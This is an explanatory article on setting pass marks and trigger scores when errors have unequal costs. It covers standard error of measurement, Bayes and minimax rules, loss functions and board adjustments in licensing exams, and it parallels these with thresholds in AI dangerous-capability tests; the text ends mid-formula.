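# Placing pass marks when errors have unequal costs and scores are uncertain, in licensing exams and AI capability tests

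## What errors does a pass mark make?

A pass mark, or cut score, is the point on a test's score scale at which a decision changes. On a licensing exam, the decision is whether a person may practise law, fly an airliner or treat patients. The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101*, a guide for the bodies that admit lawyers to practice in the United States, gives the usual rule: candidates who score at or above the mark pass, those who score below it fail, and nobody exercises judgment at that point. Companies that build large AI models also use cut scores, in tests of whether a new model could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into well-defended computer systems. This kind of cut score is called a trigger, and a model that scores at or above it needs safeguards or further testing.

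Any pass mark produces some wrong decisions because a test score only estimates competence. Candidates have good and bad days, and a candidate may do better on one set of questions than on another. A licensing board will therefore license some people who lack the required competence and reject some who have it. The two errors seldom do equal harm, and the board can shift the balance between them by moving the pass mark.

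### True score, observed score and the standard error

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, splits the score a candidate gets on the day (the observed score, X) into a true score, T, and an error, E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average score the candidate would get over many equivalent tests under the same conditions. The error is how far luck, such as a run of good guesses, moves the score on one test above or below the true score. Over many tests, the error averages zero.

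Averaging a candidate's scores removes luck but not steady bias, so the true score can still misstate competence. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, warn against reading it as a final measure of the knowledge or skill that the examiners care about. Harvill (2025), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, a teaching module first printed in 1991, gives the example of test-wiseness, or skill at taking tests. It raises a candidate's score on every version of the exam, so it is part of the true score even though it has little to do with competence.

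Testers also have to decide what counts as an equivalent test. It might mean new questions, a new day or a new marker, and Lee and Harris hold that no single answer is right for every purpose. The choice affects the estimated error. Testers often estimate error from a single sitting, which makes the estimate too small because it leaves out how people vary from day to day.

Reliability, in the definition of Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, is the extent to which scores are consistent across occasions, editions of the test and raters. As a number it runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. It describes a whole group of candidates. For the likely error in one person's score, testers use the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the gap between observed and true score:

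SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores, which measures how widely they spread around the average. The formula follows from the definitions. If errors are random, the variance of observed scores is the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors. Reliability is the true-score share of that total, so the error share is 1 − reliability. Taking the square root of the error variance converts it back into score points.

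Suppose members of a profession need a true score of at least 65 on its licensing exam, which has an average score of 70, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.85. The variance of observed scores is 100, of which 85 comes from true scores and 15 from error. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is √15, or about 3.9 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a candidate with a true score of 65 will score between about 61 and 69 on two sittings out of three, and between about 57 and 73 on nineteen out of twenty.

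That calculation goes from the true score to the observed one, and Harvill cautions against reversing it. A candidate who scores 65 does not have a two-in-three chance of a true score between 61 and 69, because that chance also depends on how true scores are distributed among the candidates. Most people who sit this exam have true scores above 65, so an observed 65 comes slightly more often from a better candidate with bad luck than from a weaker one with good luck. The figure of 3.9 is also an average. The error at a particular score, the conditional SEM, can be larger or smaller, but the example keeps it constant for simplicity.

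### The standard and the cut score

The 65 in the example is a standard, the level of true ability that separates people who should have a licence from people who should not. The cut score is the observed score at which the board's decision changes, and it need not equal the standard.

People often use "standard" and "cut" interchangeably. The teaching module *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) describes setting a standard as finding a point on the score scale that divides the observed scores. Van der Linden objects to this usage in *Some Thoughts on the Use of Decision Theory to Set Cutoff Scores*. He puts the standard on the scale of true scores and the cut on the scale of observed scores, and he argues that treating them as the same assumes a test without measurement error. On his account, the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how a barely competent candidate would do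 on each question, yields only a standard, so the board still has to work out a cut that allows for the test's errors.

A board that considers a true score of 65 sufficient can set the cut at 69 without raising the competence it requires. It is asking for stronger evidence that a candidate's true score is at least 65. This distinction matters in practice because a higher cut looks like a demand for greater competence, and candidates must score 69 whatever the board's reason.

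### Right and wrong decisions on a licensing exam

Crossing the candidate's true standing with the board's decision gives four outcomes.

| Licensing exam | True score below the standard | True score at or above the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed score below the cut: refuse** | Correct refusal | False fail |
| **Observed score at or above the cut: license** | False pass (usually the worse error) | Correct licence |

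Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, write that a false pass harms the public and, in health care, can lead to a death. A false fail ends or at least delays the candidate's career, and they point out that it can also shrink the supply of qualified practitioners. They add that a testing programme can't tell which candidates it has misclassified, only that they include some of those who scored near the pass mark.

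The chance of a mistake depends on how far the candidate's true score is from the pass mark. These are the chances of passing the example exam if score errors follow a bell curve:

| Candidate's true score | Cut at 61 | Cut at 65 | Cut at 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 15% | 2% | under 1% |
| 61 | 50% | 15% | 2% |
| 65 | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| 69 | 98% | 85% | 50% |
| 73 | over 99% | 98% | 85% |

With the pass mark at 65, a candidate whose true score is 61 has a 15% chance of getting a licence he should not have, and a candidate at 69 has a 15% chance of being wrongly refused one. If the board raises the pass mark to 69, the candidate at 61 passes only 2% of the time. But the candidate at 69 now fails half the time, and one at 65, who exactly meets the standard, fails 85% of the time. If the board instead lowers the pass mark to 61, few candidates who meet the standard fail, but half of those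 with a true score of 61 get a licence. In *A priori reliability of tests with cut score*, Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà calculate the chance of misclassification at each level of ability without the bell-curve approximation. Their calculation applies to tests that fit the Rasch model, in which the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty.

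In every column, a candidate whose true score equals the cut is equally likely to pass or fail, because errors fall above and below the true score equally often. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves the same result for a factory setting, where a buyer approves a supplier if a quality index, estimated from a sample of parts, reaches a fixed value. When the true index equals that value, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows.

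Jiang and Yang show that the zone of doubt around the cut narrows with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves its width. Likewise, making the exam four times as long with questions of the same quality would reduce the SEM from 3.9 to about 1.9. With a cut of 65, a candidate with a true score of 61 would then pass 2% of the time instead of 15%, while a candidate with a true score of 65 would still pass half the time. Better tests leave fewer candidates close enough to the cut for luck to affect their result, and moving the cut changes which candidates those are.

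### The same decisions in an AI capability test

An AI capability threshold is a level of ability, usually described in words, at which a developer holds that a model could do serious harm without stronger protections. OpenAI sets such levels in its Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities. A model meets the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without a person directing each step. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet that level. It named this evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as signs of growing risk, and described new safeguards that were guiding the pace of OpenAI's work. After more evaluations,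 OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra did meet the level, the first of its models to do so, and therefore required stronger safeguards.

In exam terms, the wording of the Critical level is a standard, which describes what a model can really do. A trigger is a cut score on a particular test that testers use to judge whether a model has reached that level. A company may weigh several tests and other evidence before it makes a declaration. The four outcomes have the same layout as before.

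| AI capability test | True capability below the dangerous level | True capability at or above the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed score below the trigger: no extra safeguards** | Correct clearance | Missed danger (usually the worse error) |
| **Observed score at or above the trigger: safeguards or further testing** | False alarm | Correct alarm |

The worse error on the exam is at the lower left, where somebody scored higher than their ability warranted, but on the AI test it is at the upper right, where a model scored lower than its ability warranted. A high score means "safe to license" on the exam and "possibly dangerous" on the AI test, so to protect the public, a cautious licensing board raises its pass mark while a cautious AI developer lowers its trigger score.

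Moving the trigger on an AI test in the wrong direction makes the test much more likely to miss a dangerous model. Suppose the test also has an SEM of 3.9 and the dangerous level is a true score of 65. A model exactly at that level would set off a trigger at 61 on 85% of tests, a trigger at 65 on 50%, and a trigger at 69 on only 15%. A developer who copied the licensing board and chose 69 might well believe that the extra four points had made the test stricter. Lowering the trigger from 65 to 61 would also increase false alarms. For a model with a true score of 61, which is below the dangerous level, the false alarm rate would rise from 15% to 50%.

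The statistical terms are also confusing, because "false positive" refers to a different error in each kind of test. Margolis and colleagues call a false pass a false positive, since the positive result on an exam is a pass. In an AI capability test, a positive result is a finding of danger, so a false positive is a false alarm, and the worse error, missing a real danger, is a false negative. Keeping false positives low is therefore protective for a licensing board but risky for an AI developer.

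AI tests also have a source of error that the standard error of measurement (SEM) leaves out. A model's score depends on how well the testers draw out its abilities with prompts, tools and repeated attempts. If they do this poorly, every score is too low and they miss more dangers. The SEM doesn't capture this error because it becomes part of the true score, as test-wiseness does on an exam.

### Which error to have more of

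No pass mark can eliminate both wrong passes and wrong fails. Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, written for the testing organisation ETS, explains that moving the mark to reduce one error necessarily raises the chance of the other, and that good test design can reduce the total but never to zero. Whoever sets the mark therefore has to decide which error does more harm.

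It is sometimes easy to decide which error is worse. Zieky and Perie give the example of airline pilots, where licensing someone who should have failed is clearly worse than failing someone who should have passed. The decision is harder for school exams. Some people think that failing a marginal pupil punishes a child for the school's faults, while others think that passing a pupil who lacks basic skills hurts both the pupil and society. Zieky and Perie regard this as a disagreement about values, which no evidence about the test can settle.

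The loss ratio, L, expresses this judgment as the harm from the worse error divided by the harm from the other. If a false pass does ten times the harm of a false fail, L is 10. Given a value for L, a formula gives the best pass mark. If one of the errors does no harm, the test is pointless. Zieky and Perie note that if passing people who deserve to fail did no harm, the best policy would be to pass everybody. By the same reasoning, a developer for whom false alarms did no harm should put the full safeguards on every model and skip the test.

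If a board leaves the pass mark at the standard, 65, without discussing which error is worse, it in effect treats passing an unqualified candidate and failing a qualified one as equally bad. Candidates equally far above and below the standard then run the same risk of a wrong result, which is hard to defend for an exam that licenses pilots.

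## Where should the cut go when one error costs more?

A licensing board that has chosen a loss ratio can calculate where to set its cut score once it decides how the loss from an error depends on the error's size. The simplest assumption is threshold loss, which assigns one loss to every false pass, whether the candidate's true score is one point below the standard or thirty, another to every false fail, and none to correct decisions.

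### The rule under threshold loss

Let a false fail cost 1 and a false pass cost L. A candidate has sat the exam, and p is the probability, given the score, that the candidate's true score meets the standard. If the board licenses this candidate, it makes a false pass with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is L × (1 − p). If it refuses, it makes a false fail with probability p, so its expected loss is p. Licensing costs no more than refusing when L × (1 − p) ≤ p, which rearranges to

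p ≥ L / (1 + L)

If the two errors are equally bad, L is 1 and the board should license anyone who is at least 50% likely to meet the standard. If a false pass is five times as bad as a false fail, the board should require a probability of at least 83%, and if it is ten times as bad, 91%. Statisticians call this a Bayes rule because p comes from Bayes' theorem, which combines the candidate's score with what the board already knew about the people who take the exam.

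The same reasoning gives a low threshold for an AI capability test, where p is the probability that the model has reached the dangerous level and the worse mistake is to leave the safeguards off. The developer should therefore apply them whenever p is at least 1/(1 + L). At L = 5 that is 17%, compared with 83% for the licensing board.

Decision theory of this kind goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on it from 1939. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser applied it to testing in their 1957 book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*. They argued that the ultimate purpose of testing is to decide which category a person belongs in (Rudner, 2009, *Scoring and Classifying Examinees Using Measurement Decision Theory*). They also distinguished decisions with a fixed quota from decisions without one. An employer with ten vacancies can hire the ten highest scorers without deciding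 what score is good enough, but a licensing board may pass everybody or nobody, so it needs a cut.

Hambleton and Novick applied the idea to classroom tests in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests* (presented at a conference in 1972 and published in a journal in 1973). They considered schools where pupils worked at their own pace and teachers used a short test after each unit to decide who went on and who needed extra work. In their example, a false pass has a loss of 8, a false fail has a loss of 1, and a pupil has an 85% chance of having mastered the unit. Passing the pupil has an expected loss of 8 × 0.15 = 1.2, and holding the pupil back has an expected loss of 0.85. The teacher should therefore hold the pupil back, because with these losses a pass is justified only when the probability of mastery is above about 89%.

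The same pupil would pass if the ratio were below 5.67. Only the ratio affects the decision, so the teacher doesn't have to put an absolute value on either error. Hambleton and Novick expected a false pass to do the most damage where later units build on earlier ones, and thought the harm from a false fail would depend largely on how long the extra work took.

Huynh's *Statistical consideration of mastery scores* (1976) and van der Linden and Mellenbergh's *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function* (1977) continued this work. Van der Linden and Mellenbergh replaced threshold loss with a loss that grows with the size of the error.

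### The best cut for the example exam

To turn a score into a probability, the board needs to know how true scores vary among its candidates. If true scores and errors on the example exam both follow bell curves, its average of 70 and reliability of 0.85 give the best estimate of a candidate's true score:

estimated true score = 70 + 0.85 × (observed score − 70)

The estimate is always closer to 70 than the observed score. A candidate who scores 60 has an estimated true score of 61.5, because a score well below average usually reflects some bad luck as well as lower ability. The true score varies around this estimate with a standard deviation of SEM × √0.85, or about 3.6 points.

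At L = 1 the board needs a probability of one half, so the estimate has to equal the standard, 65. An observed score of 64.1 gives that estimate. The best cut is slightly below the standard, even though the board regards the two errors as equally bad, because the estimate already allows for the bad luck behind a low score.

At L = 5 the board needs a probability of 83%. On a bell curve, that puts the estimate 0.97 standard deviations above the standard, at about 68.5, and the matching observed score is 68.2. The general formula, with r for reliability and z for the number of standard deviations that corresponds to L/(1 + L), is

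cut = standard − [(1 − r)/r] × (average − standard) + z × SEM/√r

For L = 5, the cut is 65 − 0.9 + 4.1 = 68.2. The −0.9 adjusts for the group's average, and the 4.1 protects against false passes, much like the SEM that many licensing boards add to their cut by convention.

| Loss ratio | Probability needed to license | Best cut | False passes per 1,000 candidates | False fails per 1,000 candidates |
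|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 64.1 | 62 | 46 |
| 2 | 67% | 65.9 | 36 | 84 |
| 5 | 83% | 68.2 | 15 | 149 |
| 10 | 91% | 69.7 | 7 | 202 |

About 706 of every 1,000 candidates meet the standard. Raising the cut from 64.1 to 68.2 prevents 47 false passes per 1,000 candidates but wrongly fails another 103 who are competent. If a false pass counts as 5 and a false fail as 1, the total loss falls from 356 to about 220. If the board weighs the two errors equally, raising the cut increases the total loss.

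### When the size of an error matters

Threshold loss suits decisions where the harm from an error does not grow with the test-taker's distance from the standard. A pupil wrongly sent to a two-week remedial unit loses two weeks, whether far above the standard or only just above it. Threshold loss suits medical licensing less well, because a doctor far below the standard puts patients at greater risk than one who narrowly misses it.

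Van der Linden and Mellenbergh used linear loss instead. The cost of licensing a candidate falls steadily as the true score rises, and the cost of refusing one rises steadily. Suppose that licensing costs A + B × (65 − true score) and refusing costs C × (true score − 65), where B and C are the costs per point and A is a fixed cost that comes with every licence. The board does best to license when

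estimated true score ≥ 65 + A/(B + C)

A practical advantage is that the board needs only the estimated true score, which it can calculate from the average score and the reliability. It no longer has to consider the spread of true scores around that estimate.

If A is zero, the best cut is 64.1 whatever the values of B and C, so a board that sets B at five times C gets the same cut as one that sets them equal. This happens because the straight-line loss continues past the standard. Licensing somebody ten points above the standard counts as a gain equal in size to the loss from licensing somebody ten points below it, and the gains and losses balance where the estimate is 65. To move the cut, the board has to include the fixed loss, A. With B = C = 1 and A = 4, the estimate has to reach 67 and the cut is 66.5.

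A board could instead count only the harm from wrong decisions. If each point of shortfall in a false pass counts five times as much as each point of excess in a false fail, the best cut for the example exam is 66.8, compared with 68.2 under threshold loss at the same ratio. The cut is lower because most people who pass wrongly near the cut fall only a little short of the standard, and the linear rule counts those passes as minor errors.

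Novick and Lindley (1978) proposed a third form, the normal ogive, which is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. It is nearly flat far below and far above the standard and changes fastest near it. This shape is plausible where harm depends on ability mainly in the borderline range, for instance if a pilot 20 points short is about as dangerous as one 30 points short. *Decision models for use with criterion-referenced tests* (van der Linden, 1980) works out the best cuts for threshold, linear and ogive loss, and also turns the expected loss into a measure of decision quality called coefficient delta.

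The best cut depends on how gradual the S-curve is. Suppose the cost of licensing falls from 5 to 0 along an ogive centred on 65, while the cost of refusing rises from 0 to 1 along the same curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of one point, the best cut is 68.3, almost the same as under threshold loss. If the standard deviation is four points, the best cut is 70.2. Licensing a candidate whose true score is exactly 65 costs the board 2.5 and refusing costs 0.5, so the board would refuse this candidate even if it knew the true score. With the four-point curve, the two costs are equal at a true score of about 68.9. A board that adopts an ogive with unequal costs therefore raises the level of competence it requires, and should check that it intends to do so.

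### Short tests

Bell curves suit long exams better than short ones. A test of 19 questions has only 20 possible scores, and luck affects a student who can answer 95% of the questions less than one who can answer 60%. For short tests, designers often use the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each student could answer a fixed proportion of a large pool of questions correctly, and that the test is a random draw from the pool, so the score behaves like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. The proportions differ between students according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve from 0 to 1. After a student takes the test, the probability curve for that student's proportion is another beta distribution. The tester gets it by adding the number of right answers to one parameter and the number of wrong answers to the other, then reads off the probability that the proportion meets the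 standard.

Mellenbergh, Koppelaar and van der Linden, in *Dichotomous decisions based on dichotomously scored items*, applied the model to a statistics course for psychology students at Utrecht. The first test had 19 three-choice questions and was taken by 184 students. To meet the teachers' standard, a student had to be able to answer 80% of the whole question pool, and the teachers had set the cut at 15. The model fitted the scores well and implied that 61% of the students met the standard. With threshold loss, the best cut and the resulting errors were as follows.

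| Relative cost of the errors | Best cut out of 19 | False passes, share of all students | False fails, share of all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fail two or three times as costly | 14 | 22.5% | 2.8% |
| Equal | 15 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| False pass twice as costly | 16 | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| False pass three times as costly | 17 | 4.0% | 26.7% |
| False pass ten times as costly | 18 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

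Mellenbergh and colleagues stopped at a ratio of three, but the last row follows from the error rates they list for every possible cut. At ten to one, even the best cut fails about two-thirds of the students who meet the standard, because 19 questions give too little information to distinguish a student at 78% from one at 82%.

Mellenbergh and colleagues also worked backwards from the teachers' cuts on five other tests in the course. All five cuts were lower than the best cut for equal losses, so they inferred that the teachers had implicitly treated a false fail as the worse error. A simpler explanation is that the teachers probably just used the 80% standard as the cut. They set it at 16 on the 20-question tests, 15 on the 19-question test and 14 on the 18-question test, all at or very close to 80% of the questions. A loss ratio inferred from an existing cut is the ratio that would make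 that cut the best one, but the people who chose the cut may have had no ratio in mind.

Huynh's *Two simple Classes of Mastery Scores based on the Beta-Binomial Model* gives formulas that a test user can work by hand. They are meant for people who want to see the consequences of different cuts before committing to a loss ratio.

### A cut that depends on the other candidates

The Bayes rule can set an awkwardly high cut when few test-takers meet the standard. On one of the five tests, only about 2% of the 163 students met the 80% standard, and with equal losses the best cut was a perfect score of 20 out of 20. Because so few had mastered the material, even a student who got 19 right had probably been lucky.

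The effect is milder in the example exam. If the candidates averaged 60 instead of 70, with the same spread and reliability, the best cut would rise from 64.1 to 65.9 at L = 1, and from 68.2 to 69.9 at L = 5. At L = 1, a candidate who scored 65 would pass in the stronger group but fail in the weaker one, even with the same answers and the same standard. Van der Linden calls this the "regression from the mean" effect, and notes that it rewards hard-working groups with low cuts and penalises weak groups with high ones.

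Mellenbergh and colleagues admit that this is a serious drawback for the individual, because a student above the standard should have a fair chance of passing whatever the others know. They defend the result for an institution that bears the combined consequences of all its decisions. The individual's objection is harder for a licensing board to dismiss. A refused candidate might accept that the exam is imprecise, but could reasonably object to failing because that year's other candidates were weak.

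### The 1984 dispute

Ronald Hambleton, whose work with Novick had brought the method to classroom tests, later had doubts about using it. In 1984 he and Dato de Gruijter published an article on the problems of setting cuts by decision theory, and van der Linden answered their five objections one by one in the same issue of *Applied Psychological Measurement*.

Two of the objections concern the group effect. The first is that students who know last year's cut was low may study less, so the best cut will change from year to year although the standard has not. The second is that students should know in advance what score they need, which is impossible if the cut depends on how everybody does. Van der Linden replies that students adjust their effort under any method, and that a Bayesian cut at least rises when a group studies less, which may lead students to work harder over time. That argument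 may hold for a course with frequent tests, but it is weak for a licensing exam, where no candidate can control how hard strangers study.

He has better answers to the problem of advance notice. A teacher can announce the standard together with a range in which the cut will fall, or can fix the cut beforehand with estimates from earlier groups. A teacher can also drop the group altogether and use a minimax rule, which picks the cut whose worst expected loss, across all possible true scores, is as small as it can be. Under threshold loss the worst cases are candidates right at the standard, and the rule balances the two errors there:

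cut = standard + z × SEM

For the example exam, the minimax rule puts the cut at the standard, 65, when L = 1 and at 68.7 when L = 5, whatever the group's average. A cut at the standard therefore implies equal losses under the minimax rule, but a loss ratio of about 1.4 under the Bayes rule with a group average of 70.

Minimax is also useful for AI tests, because it is unclear which models a new model should be compared with. The minimax trigger is 61.3 when the dangerous level is 65, the SEM is 3.9 and L = 5. This trigger is as far below the dangerous level as the licensing board's cut is above the standard.

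De Gruijter and Hambleton also asked which population a board should use to set the cut. A board could treat candidates from different schools as separate populations, each with its own cut. Van der Linden answered that the theory doesn't require subgroups and that the relevant population is the people who took the test. When fairness between groups is at stake, he argued, any method of setting cuts has to deal with the problem, and decision theory lets people do so openly by including fairness in the losses.

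The remaining two objections are that the user has to choose a statistical model that may not fit, and has to supply numbers that nobody knows accurately, including the losses and the distribution of true scores. Van der Linden advises choosing the least demanding model. Linear loss needs only the average score and the reliability, and minimax with a simple binomial model needs no estimates from the group. For the losses, he points to computer programs that ask the decision maker questions and flag inconsistent answers. He also recommends trying a range of values to see how far the cut moves.

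On the example exam, such a check supports van der Linden's view on the distribution of true scores. If the board's figure for the average is wrong by two points, the best cut changes by only about a third of a point. But with a reliability of 0.5, every point of error in the average would move the cut by a full point, so de Gruijter and Hambleton's worry is justified for short or unreliable tests.

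The check shows that a rough loss ratio is good enough, but the board still needs one. Raising L from 5 to 10 moves the cut from 68.2 to 69.7, less than half an SEM. Raising L from 1 to 10 moves the cut from 64.1 to 69.7 and increases false fails from 46 to 202 per 1,000 candidates. Minimax also requires a loss ratio, since L determines z there too. The exchange in the issue ended with De Gruijter and Hambleton's (1984) two-page *Reply to van der Linden's "Thoughts on the use of decision theory"*.

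### Can people state their losses?

In principle, a board member can reveal their loss ratio by saying how likely a candidate would have to be to meet the standard for them to be indifferent between licensing and refusing. An answer of 90% implies a loss ratio of 9, because 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. Experiments would have to test whether people can give stable and meaningful answers to questions like this.

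In *Assessing and Studying Utility Functions in Psychometric Decision Theory*, Vrijhof, Mellenbergh and van den Brink tested several methods of measuring utilities, which are losses with the sign reversed, on 30 second-year psychology students in Amsterdam. The students imagined an exam of 12 open questions with a pass mark of 6. Passing would earn them credit for four weeks of study, and mastering half the material would also take them four weeks.

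In one task, students compared pairs of situations, each combining a level of mastery with the chance of passing at that level. For example, the chance of passing was 33% at 40% mastery and 84% at 60% mastery. The students marked which situation they preferred and how strongly. In another task, the researchers told them they had passed, asked whether each of two levels of mastery was then good or bad for them, and had them split 100 points between the two levels in proportion to their value. The students then did the same assuming they had failed. Finally, they searched a book of about 1,800 graphs for the curves that best matched their feelings about passing and failing.

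The students' answers were fairly consistent. In the comparison task, a simple model that gave each situation a single value for each student reproduced the ratings with a correlation of 0.81. The point-splitting and graph tasks mostly agreed on whether an outcome was good or bad and whether its value rose or fell with mastery, but much less on the shape of the curve. Point-splitting tended to produce straight lines and the graph task produced more bends, so the shape depended partly on how the researchers asked.

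Threshold loss described the students' preferences poorly. In the graph task, only one student chose a threshold curve for passing and none chose one for failing. Linear curves were a reasonable approximation for some students, but many departed from them. These findings don't show that a licensing board would be wrong to use threshold loss, because the students were judging their own results and didn't have to protect the public.

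The study did not produce a loss ratio, because the students valued passing and failing in separate tasks and there was no way to compare the units of the two scales. If a student's answers put a false pass at −10 on the passing scale and a false fail at −3 on the failing scale, the ratio is not necessarily 10 to 3. Vrijhof and colleagues describe how researchers could put the values on one scale by repeating the comparison task with a second pass mark. This changes the chance of passing at each level of mastery, which gives two equations for the two unknown values at each level. They had used only one pass mark, so they could not do this with their own data. The experiment shows that people can express their preferences about test results with some consistency, but not whether they can express the loss ratio that the Bayes rule needs.

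### Why Rudner thinks the method deserves more use

Twenty-five years after the dispute, Rudner was surprised that decision theory had not attracted more attention among testing specialists. Much of the research on computerised pass-fail tests used item response theory, which places each candidate on a continuous scale of ability before applying a cut. Rudner considers this a laborious way to reach a yes-or-no answer. Item response theory also makes restrictive assumptions and needs large samples to calibrate the questions. His version of decision theory assumes only that, within each category of candidate, the answers to different questions are independent. He argues that his method can work with very few pilot candidates, can classify people more accurately than item response theory when there are few questions, and is fairly easy to explain. He recommends it especially for small licensing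 and certification exams, and urges colleagues to re-examine the papers of the 1970s.

Rudner's illustration uses three questions. Masters of the subject answer them correctly 60%, 80% and 60% of the time, and non-masters 30%, 60% and 50% of the time. A candidate gets the first two right and the third wrong, which has a probability of about 0.19 for a master and 0.09 for a non-master. The answers alone point to mastery, but only 20% of candidates are masters, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that this candidate is one is about 35%. If the two errors are equally bad, the examiner should fail the candidate. If a false fail is twice as bad as a false pass, which Rudner mentions as a possibility, the probability of mastery needs to be only one third, and the candidate passes.

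The method also requires someone to set the standard and sort a group of people by it before the calculation can start, a drawback that Rudner's list of advantages leaves out. The percentages for masters and non-masters have to come from people whose category the examiner already knows, or from existing scores that the examiner has converted into categories.

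## Why do licensing boards move a cut by the standard error?

Typically, a panel of practitioners recommends a score, and the licensing board, which has the authority to set the cut, adopts that score or moves it. Boards and their advisers often measure the move in standard errors. A board might raise the cut by one standard error to protect the public, or lower it by one to give candidates the benefit of the doubt.

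### From the panel's number to the board's cut

*Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, describes the most common procedure, a modified Angoff method. A panel of judges first agrees on a profile of the minimally qualified candidate, somebody with just enough knowledge to deserve the credential. Each judge then estimates this candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The judges discuss the questions on which they differ most and may change their estimates, sometimes after seeing how real candidates did. The recommended cut is found by adding up each judge's estimates and averaging the totals.

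The panel only recommends a pass mark. Cizek (1996), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, writes that whoever has authority over the exam must review the recommendation and may reject, adjust or approve it. Some boards say they always use the panel's average or let their testing specialist decide. Foley and Owens (2020), in *Integrating Policymakers into the Standard Setting Process*, reply that both habits are policy decisions and that the board remains responsible for the result.

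There is little advice on how far to move a cut. The usual reference is Geisinger and McCormick's 2010 article, which lists ten considerations for boards to weigh after a panel has finished. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy*, found that the article does not tell advisers how to use these considerations. Fabrey and colleagues ask for a clear rationale and say that an adjustment "may be arbitrary but should not be capricious". They mention measurement error as one possible rationale but do not say how large the shift should be.

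Elizabeth Witt, a testing specialist, described how far a cut typically moves when she spoke to the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy in 2002. Thomas reports her comments, about an invented certification exam for Disney employees, in *Unscrambling the Mysteries of Cut Scores*. If a governing board finds the panel's cut unacceptable, Witt said, advisers typically move it up or down within one SEM. They also look at a range from two SEMs below the panel's recommendation to two above, and choose a point inside it. They usually adjust the cut only once. Later editions of the exam keep the same standard through equating, a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty.

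### Two standard errors

Witt said that working within this range "adjusts for human error". However, the SEM measures chance variation in candidates' scores, not errors by judges. Fabrey and colleagues treat the two kinds of error as separate grounds for changing a cut. The standard error of the panel's recommendation measures how much the recommended cut would vary from one panel to another.

The simplest estimate of the panel's standard error is the standard deviation of the judges' recommendations divided by the square root of the number of judges. Suppose 12 judges on the example exam recommend cuts that average 65, with a standard deviation of 5. The panel's standard error is 5/√12, or about 1.4 points, compared with an SEM of 3.9. Cizek cautions that this formula assumes judges are drawn at random and independently of one another, which often isn't the case. Judges who have discussed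 the questions also tend to converge, so the formula can understate the panel's uncertainty.

More questions on the exam reduce the SEM, and more judges reduce the panel's error. Measurement error raises some scores and lowers others, but a panel that recommends 67 when most panels would recommend 65 misplaces the cut for every candidate until the next standard-setting study. Fabrey and colleagues put the usual interval between studies at about five years.

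Neither measurement error nor the panel's error justifies moving the cut by itself. Measurement error lifts a borderline candidate over the cut as often as it drops one below, so it gives the board a reason to raise the cut only if a false pass is worse than a false fail. The panel's error is symmetrical too. Another panel might have chosen 63.6 or 66.4, but 65 is still the best single estimate. The panel's error does let the board move the cut a point or two from 65 on other evidence, such as a second panel's result, without contradicting its experts. On the example exam, two of the panel's standard errors either side of 65 give a range of 62 to 68. Witt's range of two SEMs would run from 57 to 73, far wider than the judges' uncertainty justifies.

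When a false pass is the worse error, uncertainty about the standard slightly strengthens the case for raising the cut. The standard error of measurement (SEM), 3.9, and the panel's standard error, 1.4, combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 4.1. If a false pass is five times as bad as a false fail and the board knows nothing about the candidates beyond their scores, including the panel's error raises the best cut from 68.7 to 69.0. Adding one full SEM and one full panel error would instead put the cut at 70.3, which is best only if a false pass is about nine times as bad as a false fail.

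If testing staff write only "S.E.", a board can't tell which kind of shift it is approving. Foley and Owens show sample feedback that a board might receive for an information technology certificate, with the pass rate at the chosen cut of 38 and at one and two standard errors on either side. They don't say which standard error it is. At the chosen cut, 59% of candidates pass. Two standard errors down, at 35, 72% pass, and two up, at 41, only 41% do. The pass rate changes this much over six points because many candidates score near the cut. Raising the cut by two standard errors would fail the 90 candidates who scored 38, 39 or 40.

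The panel's standard error also leaves out the effect of the method. In a case that Davis-Becker and Buckendahl adapted from real work, one group of teachers set cuts on a school district's mathematics test in several ways. For the second of four levels, a version of the Angoff method gave a cut of 34% of the marks. The teachers also sorted their own pupils into levels, and the scores of those groups gave a cut of 48%. The lower cut put 2% of pupils in the bottom level, and the higher one put 12% there. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl suspected that the teachers had a motive to keep the Angoff cut low, because the results would reflect on them, and advised the district to aim for the middle of the range. Repeating the Angoff exercise with more teachers who had the same motive would have reduced the panel's standard error without bringing the cut closer to 48%.

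### The loss ratio inside a shift

A board that moves the cut by some number of SEMs has in effect chosen a loss ratio, even if nobody in the room mentioned one. Suppose the board knows nothing about the candidates except their scores. A candidate who scores k SEMs above the standard then meets it with probability Φ(k), the share of a bell curve that lies below a point k standard deviations above its centre. The Bayes rule licenses a candidate when that probability is at least L/(1 + L). A cut placed k SEMs above the standard is therefore the best cut only when Φ(k) = L/(1 + L), which rearranges to

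L = Φ(k) / (1 − Φ(k))

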